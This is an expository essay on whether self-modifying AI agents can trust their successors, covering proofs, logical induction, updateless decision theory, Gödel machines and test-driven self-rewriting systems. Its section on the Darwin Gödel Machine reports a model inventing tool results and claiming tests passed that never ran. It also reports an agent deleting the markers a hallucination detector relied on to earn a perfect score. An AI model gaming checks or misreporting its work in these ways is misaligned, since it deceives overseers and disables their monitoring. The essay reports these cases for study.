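1. Suppose R and G are both true. By R, the agent is certain that G-and-R is less probable than R, so it is certain of G. But then G-and-R is exactly as probable as R, which contradicts G. R and G therefore cannot both be true.
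2. It follows that G-and-R has probability 0, while R has probability 0.1. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that the first number is below 0.05 and the second above it, so it is certain of G.
3. If the agent is certain of G, then G-and-R has the same probability as R, which is 0.1 and not 0.

This result ended a plan to start with a low degree of belief in the principle and strengthen it by repeated updating. A weaker principle with a margin of error might still work. In the discussion of the result, one participant shows that such a principle holds for each sentence separately, but recalls a proof by Christiano that no agent can believe it of all sentences at once if the margin is small. Another participant thinks somebody should check that proof. The difficulty resembles the way PA can prove every instance of some general statements without proving the statements themselves.

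### Certain that someone else will press

Fallenstein proved in 2014 that an agent built on Christiano's principle can still fall into the procrastination paradox, leaving the button to its successors forever. To see how, suppose the agents on successive days all use the same function P, and each presses the button only if P gives a probability below 1 to the statement "somebody will press the button on a later day".

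1. Suppose the agent on day 1 gives this statement a probability below 1. It then sees some chance that nobody presses after day 1.
2. If nobody presses after day 1, the agent on day 2 doesn't press. By its rule, it must be certain that somebody will press after day 2. The agent on day 1 therefore sees some chance that P gives "somebody will press after day 2" a probability of 1.
3. By the converse form of the reflection principle, P really does give that statement a probability of 1.
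4. Any press after day 2 is also a press after day 1, so the agent on day 1 must be certain of a later press. This contradicts step 1.

The same argument applies on every other day. Each agent is certain that a later one will press the button, so no agent ever does. The outcome is the same if the agents wait whenever they are at least 99% sure of a later press, because the same steps show that they always are. P remains coherent because it can give all its weight to nonstandard models, in which the button is pressed on a day that comes after every ordinary day.

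*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* has a similar proof for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about any program's output, including programs that consult the oracle. If someone asks whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above 30%, the oracle answers correctly, except that it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 30%. Researchers developed these oracles from Christiano's principle, and the exception serves the same purpose as the principle's open intervals.

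In the oracle version, an agent must press the button if the probability of a later press is below 1. Otherwise, it may press or wait. Suppose the probability that some agent presses on or after a given day were below 1. The probability of a press after that day would also be below 1, so that day's agent would have to press. This would make the first probability 1, contradicting the assumption. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1 to a press, but this prediction is compatible with every agent waiting.

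So requiring near-certainty instead of proof avoids the Löbian obstacle but not the procrastination paradox. This supports Fallenstein and Soares's view that the paradox is not specific to formal proof. As before, the agent can avoid it by discounting.

### Self-trust in a market

Christiano's function exists only as a mathematical object, but in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a way for a program to compute probabilities for mathematical statements. In their framework, logical induction, the probabilities are prices in a market. On day n, a share in the statement φ costs P<sub>n</sub>(φ) and is worth 1 if φ is true. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Quick" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

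*Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, explains why the standard is this modest. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who breaks them. This argument assumes that the bookmaker and the customer know the same things, including the logical consequences of what they know. A bookmaker who has calculated for longer can always win bets about mathematics, so logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit the prices easily.

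If a logical inductor's prices were predictably lower than the prices it would set later, a trader could buy now and sell at a profit. The inductor therefore comes to trust its own later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem makes this exact:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\big)\big]\ \gtrsim_n\ p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n\big)\big]$$

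| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ<sub>n</sub> | one statement for each day n, from a list that a program can generate quickly |
| f(n) | a later day, which a program can work out by the time it arrives |
| p<sub>n</sub> | a threshold probability, which may depend in a computable and continuous way on the prices so far |
| 𝟙(φ<sub>n</sub>) | 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true, 0 if it is false |
| Ind | 0 if the later price is at most p<sub>n</sub>, 1 if it is above p<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, and rising steadily in between |
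| δ<sub>n</sub> | a positive number, from a list that a program can generate quickly |
| 𝔼<sub>n</sub> | the expected value according to the prices on day n |
| ≳<sub>n</sub> | the left side is at least the right side, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows |

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the inductor assigns a probability of about 50% to its later price for φ being above 0.9. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the inductor must assign a probability of at least about 0.45 to "my later price is above 0.9 and φ is true". This means that its current probability for φ, conditional on its later price being above 0.9, should be at least about 0.9. Ind uses a gradual threshold because the liar paradox would return if the inductor had to treat 0.9 and 0.9001 completely differently.

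This kind of trust suits the controller because it applies to statements that the controller hasn't yet settled. But the theorem doesn't limit the error on any particular day, so the controller cannot rely on it tonight. The error also matters more for unlikely events. If the inductor assigns only a 0.1% chance to its later price being above 0.9, the right side is 0.0009, and an error of that size makes the guarantee empty. The theorem also covers only later prices that the same inductor produces after more calculation, not those from a supplier's new program, which might calculate them differently.

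### Actions the agent does not expect to take

A controller also needs more than reliable predictions, because it has to compare what would happen under each possible action. It will take only one, so the evidence can never show that it was wrong about the others.

A participant in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a case where this fails. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%", which must have a probability of exactly 10%. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Option B always pays 5. Option A seems worth 9, so the agent should choose it.

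But an agent that satisfies the reflection principle can consistently choose B. If it is certain that it will choose B, choosing A has a probability of 0, and the principle barely limits what the agent believes would happen if it chose A. It might believe that G would then have a probability of 60%, which would make A worth only 4, so it chooses B, as it expected to. Another participant points out that we can't just require the principle to hold after every imagined choice. An agent that imagined choosing A and knew how it makes decisions would have to conclude that A was the better option, even though it prefers B.

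### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. The two agents can be one program at two moments, or they can be separate, such as a person and an AI system. A property tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones even when they could remove the property.

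The definition concerns what the agent wants given its own beliefs, which need not be true. An agent with foolish beliefs may be content with a foolish successor. A procrastinating agent can also trust its successors, because it is certain that one of them will press the button and sees no need to change any of them.

Whether an agent trusts its successor depends partly on how it makes decisions. Suppose Omega, a being that perfectly predicts the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can only lose money by paying, so it refuses if it follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories. But before the toss, a successor that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average and one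 that refuses is worth nothing, so the agent would want to rewrite its successor to pay.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays Omega. In Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation o separately:

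$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a\in A_o}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

Here u is the agent's utility, A<sub>o</sub> is the set of actions available after observing o, and p is the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with. Inside the expectation, π\*(o) = a means "I respond to o with a".

Choosing responses separately can cause a coordination problem. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red button and a green one, and then forgets its choice. Someone tells it that this is the second round and asks it to choose again. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. Green is clearly the better plan. But if the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red in the other round, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It chooses red, and it may reason the same way in both rounds. Dai's second version,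 UDT 1.1, solves this by choosing the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\big)$$

### Two theorems that assume too much

In Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot can modify its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The agent's effective policy is the one that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification, by replacing every modification with the pretence and including the forced responses from the start.

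Theorem 1 shows that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, given one assumption. The assumption, Policy Fairness, is that a policy's value depends only on its effective behaviour, so the corresponding effective policy is always just as good. This rules out worlds like Orseau and Ring's spiteful environment, which punishes an agent for its code instead of its behaviour. Some such assumption is necessary, since an environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged.

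The theorem shows little about trust, because a single calculation fixes all of the agent's responses in advance. The agent never has to rely on a later decision that it can't foresee, so the result does not meet the Vingean principle. A real agent of any power also couldn't work out all its responses in one enormous calculation before it started.

Under UDT 1.0, the agent makes each choice while uncertain about its other choices. Theorem 2 shows that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action either, given Policy Fairness and a second assumption, Policy Coordination. Under Policy Coordination, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. The agent facing the red and green buttons violates this assumption because it judges green to be the worse choice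 in each round, even though always choosing green is the better policy.

The proof compares the agent's policy with its effective version. Policy Fairness implies that the two are equally good overall. Policy Coordination then requires the agent to judge the harmless action in the effective version at least as good as the self-modification. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not because of how it makes them.

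### A theorem about an unknown choice

Theorem 3 also concerns UDT 1.0, but the agent has to reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose the greenhouse controller can install a patch tonight that makes it wait if tomorrow is cloudy. Five assumptions ensure that it never strictly prefers a patch of this kind to every action that leaves its code alone:

| Assumption | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|
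| Limited Self-Modification | A patch changes the controller's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response does not install a further patch. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Installing a patch that forces the controller to wait is worth the same as pretending to install it, given that the controller will wait anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Consider the best pair of actions, one for tonight and one for tomorrow. If the controller learns only that tomorrow's action will come from the best pair, it expects at least as much as if it knew which action that was. |
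| Action Coordination | The controller is certain that the action that will look best tomorrow, judged alone, is also tomorrow's action in the best pair that involves no patch tonight. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The controller is certain that tomorrow's program will take whatever action the UDT 1.0 formula selects. |

Suppose the best pair is worth 0.80. The proof has four steps:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the patch is worth the same as a pair of ordinary actions, namely pretending tonight and waiting tomorrow. No pair is worth more than the best one, so the patch is worth at most 0.80.
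2. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the controller expects at least 0.80 if it acts well tonight without a patch and knows only that tomorrow's action will come from the best pair.
3. By Action Coordination, that action is the one that will look best to tomorrow's program.
4. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the controller is already certain that tomorrow's program will take the action that looks best to it. It therefore expects at least 0.80 without a patch.

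This theorem meets the Vingean principle because the controller only has to know how tomorrow's program will decide, not whether it will water or wait. Unlike the proof-based controller, it also doesn't need to prove that everything its successor proves is true.

The second step is the weak point. Suppose the controller calculates tonight that the best pair has a value of 0.80, but expects only 0.77 from whatever tomorrow's program picks, because it knows its calculations are sometimes wrong. The assumption then fails, since a patch that forces the action it now favours looks 0.03 better than leaving tomorrow's program free to choose.

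The assumption requires the controller to know exactly how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate has to be as good as if it knew its later action.

The assumption is reasonable if tomorrow's program will have calculated for longer and its estimates are reliable, because a choice based on better information is at least as good on average. But the agent was supposed to establish that its later estimates are reliable. Logical induction's self-trust theorem plausibly provides part of that justification in the long run.

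Demski, Hsia and Rapoport present their theorems as mathematical sketches and admit other weaknesses. The assumptions contain expectations about expectations, so the agent's probability function has to describe itself. Christiano's framework could make sense of this, but nobody can compute it. The theorem also severely limits self-modification, since it lets the agent change its response to only one observation, while a real update usually changes responses to a vast number. They expect that this limit can be relaxed considerably, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't learn from experience how good the change was.

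### An updateless agent that is still calculating

A more realistic agent would combine UDT with logical induction, but this is difficult. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to calculate. A controller that used those beliefs to make commitments would be bound by commitments that had no sound basis.

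The agent therefore needs to know when to use what it has learned. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport illustrate this with a second version of Omega's game, in which the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11 and refuse when it is above. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the probability of another head is 11/12, so it should refuse. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay, as in the original game. An updateless agent should use evidence unless doing so would affect how it fares in other possible situations. Nobody yet knows how to get this behaviour when the evidence comes from the agent's own calculations.

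These results are hard to treat as observations. An agent that has thought for longer differs from its earlier self in its whole set of beliefs, so a policy would have to give an action for every possible set of beliefs. But a sentence that lists all the inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for the probabilities of such long sentences, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture that such rules will eventually allow a more realistic version of their theorem.

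In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) expects a satisfactory theory of this kind to be very hard to find. The best current proposals outperform every method that runs in polynomial time, but they need exponential time. He instead asks how an embedded agent should act if it had unlimited computing power.

### Self-trust in AIXI with a reflective oracle

Wyeth gives a version of AIXI a reflective oracle so that it can predict its own actions along with its observations. The agent plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions, so it can learn that it will not always act as intended. For example, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site might flip bits in a cleanup robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, while Wyeth's agent can learn to stay out.

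But the same uncertainty can stop the agent from doing things it does well. In an example that Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it could also choose to sink once in the water. If it isn't sure whether it would swim or sink, it may never jump in and so never find out. An earlier proof that a similar agent becomes optimal avoided this problem with a technical condition that, in Wyeth's view, practically assumes the conclusion.

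Wyeth tried to replace this condition with an explicit assumption of self-trust. The agent must assign a probability of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that both describes its environment correctly and predicts that the agent will keep following its own decision rule. The proposed theorem was that, in a deterministic environment, the agent's policy is arbitrarily close to optimal if δ is small enough. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, though a different kind of oracle might make a repair possible.

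The swimmer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will follow its usual rule, which keeps it on the shore. If it follows the rule, the probability that it jumps in is 0. So when the agent considers what would happen if it jumped, it rules out the hypothesis that it follows the rule, and its answer depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. If it sinks in most of those cases, it stays on the shore, as it expected to.

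An agent that planned several steps ahead, as AIXI does, would jump in because it would assume that it was going to swim. But then it could not learn that radiation changes its actions. Wyeth suspects that some such tradeoff is unavoidable.

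## Proof or testing: the Gödel machine, its descendants and how much confidence is enough

The results on self-trust hold only in the long run, or under assumptions that nobody has shown a real program to meet, so the greenhouse controller can't use them to decide whether to install tonight's update. It could still require a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, or it could run the new code for a while and measure its performance. Researchers have recently built programs that rewrite themselves based on test scores alone.

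### A machine that proves its own upgrades

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that has one lifetime to earn as much reward as it can. Its initial software includes an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the world and may perform quite poorly. A proof searcher runs alongside the solver and looks for a better program to replace all of the software, including the proof searcher itself.

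The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. It then runs short programs, called proof techniques, that each try to generate a proof. A technique can add a line only if the line is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic or records what is in the machine's memory, so every step is valid.

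The searcher gives more time to likelier techniques. In phase $i$, it runs every technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for $2^i P(w)$ steps. Suppose a technique has ten instructions, each chosen from two equally likely options, and needs 1,000 steps. Its probability is 1/1024, and it finishes in phase 20, after the searcher has spent at most about two million steps on everything. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest technique. But for a technique of 100 such instructions, that constant is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine will reduce it by improving its own searcher.

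The machine switches to a new program when it has proved this target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $u$ is the expected reward from then until the end of the machine's life. Setting the switchbit to 1 hands control to the new program, so the left side is the value of switching at time $t_1$, and the right side is the value of keeping the current code. $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time.

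Schmidhuber's claim of optimality depends on counting continued search as part of carrying on. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 0.60 a day. It finds a program that would earn 0.65 a day and never search again, but its present searcher would find one tomorrow that earns 0.90 a day. Switching now is worth 100 × 0.65 = 65, and waiting is worth 0.60 + 99 × 0.90 = 89.7. The target theorem, that switching now is worth more than waiting, is false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine does make is "globally optimal".

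This claim means only that the rewrite is better than waiting for whatever the present searcher would find later, but it need not be the best program anyone could write. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough, because a consistent but unsound theory could prove a false target theorem and so justify a harmful rewrite.

Since $u$ covers the rest of the machine's life, a proof of the target theorem also accounts for every later rewrite the new program will make. Schmidhuber says all the levels of self-improvement are "collapsed into one". As with EU, the machine can compare the two sides without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Installing it takes a negligible share of the machine's life, so proving the change worthwhile may be easy.

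### Where the proofs run out

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. They find one point of failure on each side of the target theorem.

The new program is on the left side. If it is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the present machine runs into the Löbian obstacle. The present machine could approve successors with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

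The machine also has trouble with the right side, the value of carrying on unchanged. It cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they contain a contradiction, its unchanged self might accept a proof of anything, and the proof searcher might happen to use the contradiction to get an excellent policy approved. Suppose the machine can prove that a rewrite is worth 0.8, while carrying on is really worth 0.6. It still can't prove that carrying on is worth less than 0.8, because it can't rule out that its unchanged self will find a policy worth 1 in this way. It therefore can't show that the rewrite is strictly better.

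Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does no harm. This helps with some rewrites. If a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one and leaves later decisions unchanged, the two sides are equal whether or not the axioms are consistent. But if the rewrite changes later decisions, the machine again needs an upper limit on the value of carrying on. Even Schmidhuber's faster proof searcher may run into this difficulty, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, which the machine cannot establish without trusting its axioms.

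Schmidhuber's paper predates this criticism, but it addresses the question of what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it has proved that the change is useful, given all the later changes it leads to. He is right about what the proof has to show, but Fallenstein and Soares doubt that the machine can find such a proof.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. This doesn't worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely approve new software after testing it, without a proof. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning programs also tested changes to the way they learned. They periodically checked whether reward was coming in faster and undid the changes that had not led to a lasting speed-up.

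He preferred proof because testing can take too long. If a rewrite affects the rest of a machine's lifetime, a complete test of it takes all of that time, so the machine can test only one program. A proof can predict the result without running the test.

### Running the successor instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs, which they consider impossible in practice for most changes. For example, no one can prove that an extra tool for running tests will help a coding program, even if it seems certain to. The effect depends on the task and on how the program's language model was trained, and no one has axioms that describe how these affect the result.

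Their system consists of coding agents. Each is a language model inside a Python program that lets it read, edit and run code. The model itself never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, with a preference for high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test runs, propose one new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
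3. Run the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks tried from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems in Python, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose between the results.

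Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with components removed. When the initial agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When they removed the archive, so that each working agent replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected those two agents. A Gödel machine could accept a temporary setback because its utility function counts later results, but it would have to prove the benefit in advance.

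With the archive, a bad successor wastes only one test run, in an isolated environment with a time limit, and its parent is still available. The greenhouse controller, by contrast, can keep a copy of its old code but can't restore the seedlings that a bad successor has killed. The agents in the archive also never have to judge their successors, because a separate program that they cannot edit runs the tests and chooses the parents.

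### A perfect score for the wrong program

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When its record of past commands grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. It once wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the initial agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding imitation and up to 2 if it also used tools every time. The agents could not see the scoring code while they modified themselves.

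Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. Anyone who read the modified code could see this, but a rule that installed the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one. Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see how they were scored.

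A greenhouse controller could raise its score in the same way by disconnecting the sensor that reports wilting. Proof does not remove this danger, because a suggester can also exploit a mistake in the definition of EU. But a proof fails in this way only if the definition is wrong, while a test also fails if the program can interfere with the measurement.

### Rewriting the part that rewrites

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that as an agent gets better at its task, it also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding agents because self-modification is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own program.

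Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put two parts into one editable program, one that does the task and one that modifies the program. The second part can rewrite itself as well. They ran the system five times for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted particular research papers. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on test tasks that the agents had not seen:

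| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Modifying part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the later gain came from learning the format, so the improvement in paper review looks larger than it was.

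A transfer experiment is more relevant to trust in successors. Zhang and colleagues took agents from these runs and gave them a new task, marking answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the modifying part and let it produce new versions for 50 rounds. The best versions had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the initial agent made the modifications. Transferring only the modifying part gave an improvement of 0.620, and transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100. The system had apparently learned something general about producing better successors.

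The agents began to keep records of which versions had done well and notes on why. One found that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, the reviewer was right 63% of the time. According to the notes, one correction went too far and left a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers, and the next modification was an attempt to fix this.

Zhang and colleagues selected agents for transfer by how much each agent's descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to more distant descendants. This measure is close to Orseau and Ring's definition because it values a program partly by its successors. But it can only be calculated once the descendants exist, and the greenhouse controller has to decide before its successor has produced any.

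The evidence that these gains build on each other is weaker. The part of the agent that makes modifications was again free to change. After 200 rounds of marking mathematics, runs that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

### What a score says about untested situations

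A test score is an estimate from a sample, so part of it is luck. In the Polyglot experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full set. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about seven percentage points. Luck matters more when the system picks the highest scorer from dozens of agents, because that agent was probably lucky as well as good.

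The test can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose problems people had checked. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is still some evidence of improvement, because both agents used the same language model and faced the same kinds of faulty test. But the figures are a less reliable measure of programming ability than they appeared in 2025.

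Some of the improvement carried over to other conditions. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks tried, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. These results are good evidence that the changes were not merely tricks for one test. However, they cover broadly similar programming tasks, so they provide little evidence of what the agents would do with a different sort of power or opportunity.

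Rare failures are harder to rule out. A thousand good mornings in a row made a failure rate above about 0.3% hard to believe. The controller would need about three million in a row, or 8,200 years of good mornings, to make a rate above one in a million equally hard to believe. A simulator could run that many in an afternoon, but the result would apply only to simulated mornings.

Even three million tests show nothing about a situation that none of them includes. Suppose the new code waters sensibly below 40°C and opens every valve above that. If no test includes a heatwave, the code gets a perfect score. A proof about every possible observation would cover the heatwave even if nobody had thought to test for one, provided that the axioms describe heatwaves correctly. But testing can reveal a fact about the greenhouse that nobody thought to put in the axioms, such as a valve that sticks.

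A score also usually measures only what the new program does, not which successors it will approve. A program could water perfectly during a month of tests and then accept the supplier's next update without checking it.

### Changes that carry proofs

Amin, who wants every self-modification to come with a proof, describes a way to use inventive but unreliable programs without trusting them. A proposer submits a change with evidence for it, and a small "gate" checks the evidence mechanically. The proposer can be a language model, since language models can now write both the change and the proof.

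Amin's working example is a stack of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below it, and a program can change the rules by which it runs. One such change would make a number at the start of an expression mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate requires a proof in Lean that the change is a conservative extension, meaning it adds new behaviour without altering the old. The gate accepts this change, and adding 1 and 2 still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

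If each change preserves all earlier behaviour, any sequence of changes does too. The gate's guarantee therefore lasts without any prediction of later changes or any check that the new version's own proofs are true. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one the greenhouse controller needs. Under the same rule, the controller could learn to operate a new fertiliser pump but could never correct the way it waters under cloud, because that would change existing behaviour. A rule that allowed any change at least as good as the old code would again require a proof of the target theorem, with the same difficulties.

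The gate's rule can also change, but only if the gate one level up approves. That gate needs its own rule, so the question of trust recurs at each level. Amin lists the logic of such repeated approvals as an open problem.

### Whether careful reasoning is enough

People also change their minds and habits without proofs or many tests. In 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, raised this as an objection to MIRI's research in an exchange with Fallenstein. He argued that people can reason fairly reliably about how they and others will behave, and that they don't seem to run into Löb's theorem. He saw no good reason to expect AI to be fundamentally different.

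Steinhardt also described how a program might check a replacement for the routine that chooses its actions. Comparing two arbitrary routines is probably impossible, but the program can pick a replacement that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every possible transition between them, and check them all. For example, the greenhouse controller could sort its beds into dry, moist and flooded, and confirm that no sequence of actions by the new routine leads to a flood. Steinhardt noted that engineers have verified fairly complex systems with such methods.

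Fallenstein replied that this works only if the program understands its replacement in detail. Suppose each program builds the next, up to the millionth. The 999,999th program may be far more intelligent than the first and use principles that the first could not follow, so the first cannot list the millionth program's transitions. It has to argue that each program will build only safe ones because its predecessor made sure of this. That argument relies on the later programs' reasoning, so Löb's theorem applies.

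Steinhardt suggested a simpler approach, requiring a proof of safety for every modification. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from this proposal, which is how it encountered the Löbian obstacle.

Another participant in the discussion made the objection using the example of a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a flawless safety module vetoes any plan that might press it. The arm's planner is now allowed to rewrite the software, subject to the same veto. It would seem absurd for the module to refuse to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, and it probably wouldn't have to, since it can show that the two routines return the same lists. A new planner is harder to approve, because if the module approves it on the grounds that it can veto the planner's bad plans, the module is relying on its own later verdicts.

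Fallenstein worried that human reasoning isn't reliable enough, but did not claim that it suffers from the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. The emulation would end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realised that careful thought could not make it confident enough and gave up most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence.

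Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he and Fallenstein differed on how likely it was that some form of reasoning resembles human reasoning, avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for self-modification. He thought this likely, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and doubted that researchers would find such reasoning by accident. Neither could settle the matter with a real example. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that ran into the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but not a realistic one, because nobody could yet write down a generally capable AI that worked in the real world.

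### A thousand rewrites in a row

Fallenstein's argument depends on how quickly small risks add up. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 rewrites, and each has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of being bad. The probability that all of them are good is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

An agent that is 99.9% sure of every rewrite is therefore more likely than not to make a bad one. The requirement becomes much stricter as the number of rewrites grows:

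| Chance that one rewrite is bad | All of 1,000 are good | All of 1,000,000 are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

Testing alone could hardly meet these standards. The agent would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be fairly confident that a program's failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, and it would have to repeat them for each new program.

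However, real rewrites are rarely independent. Suppose the same tests approve all 1,000, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the tests have a gap that makes every rewrite bad. Otherwise, every rewrite is good. Each rewrite still has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad, but the probability that all are good is now 0.999.

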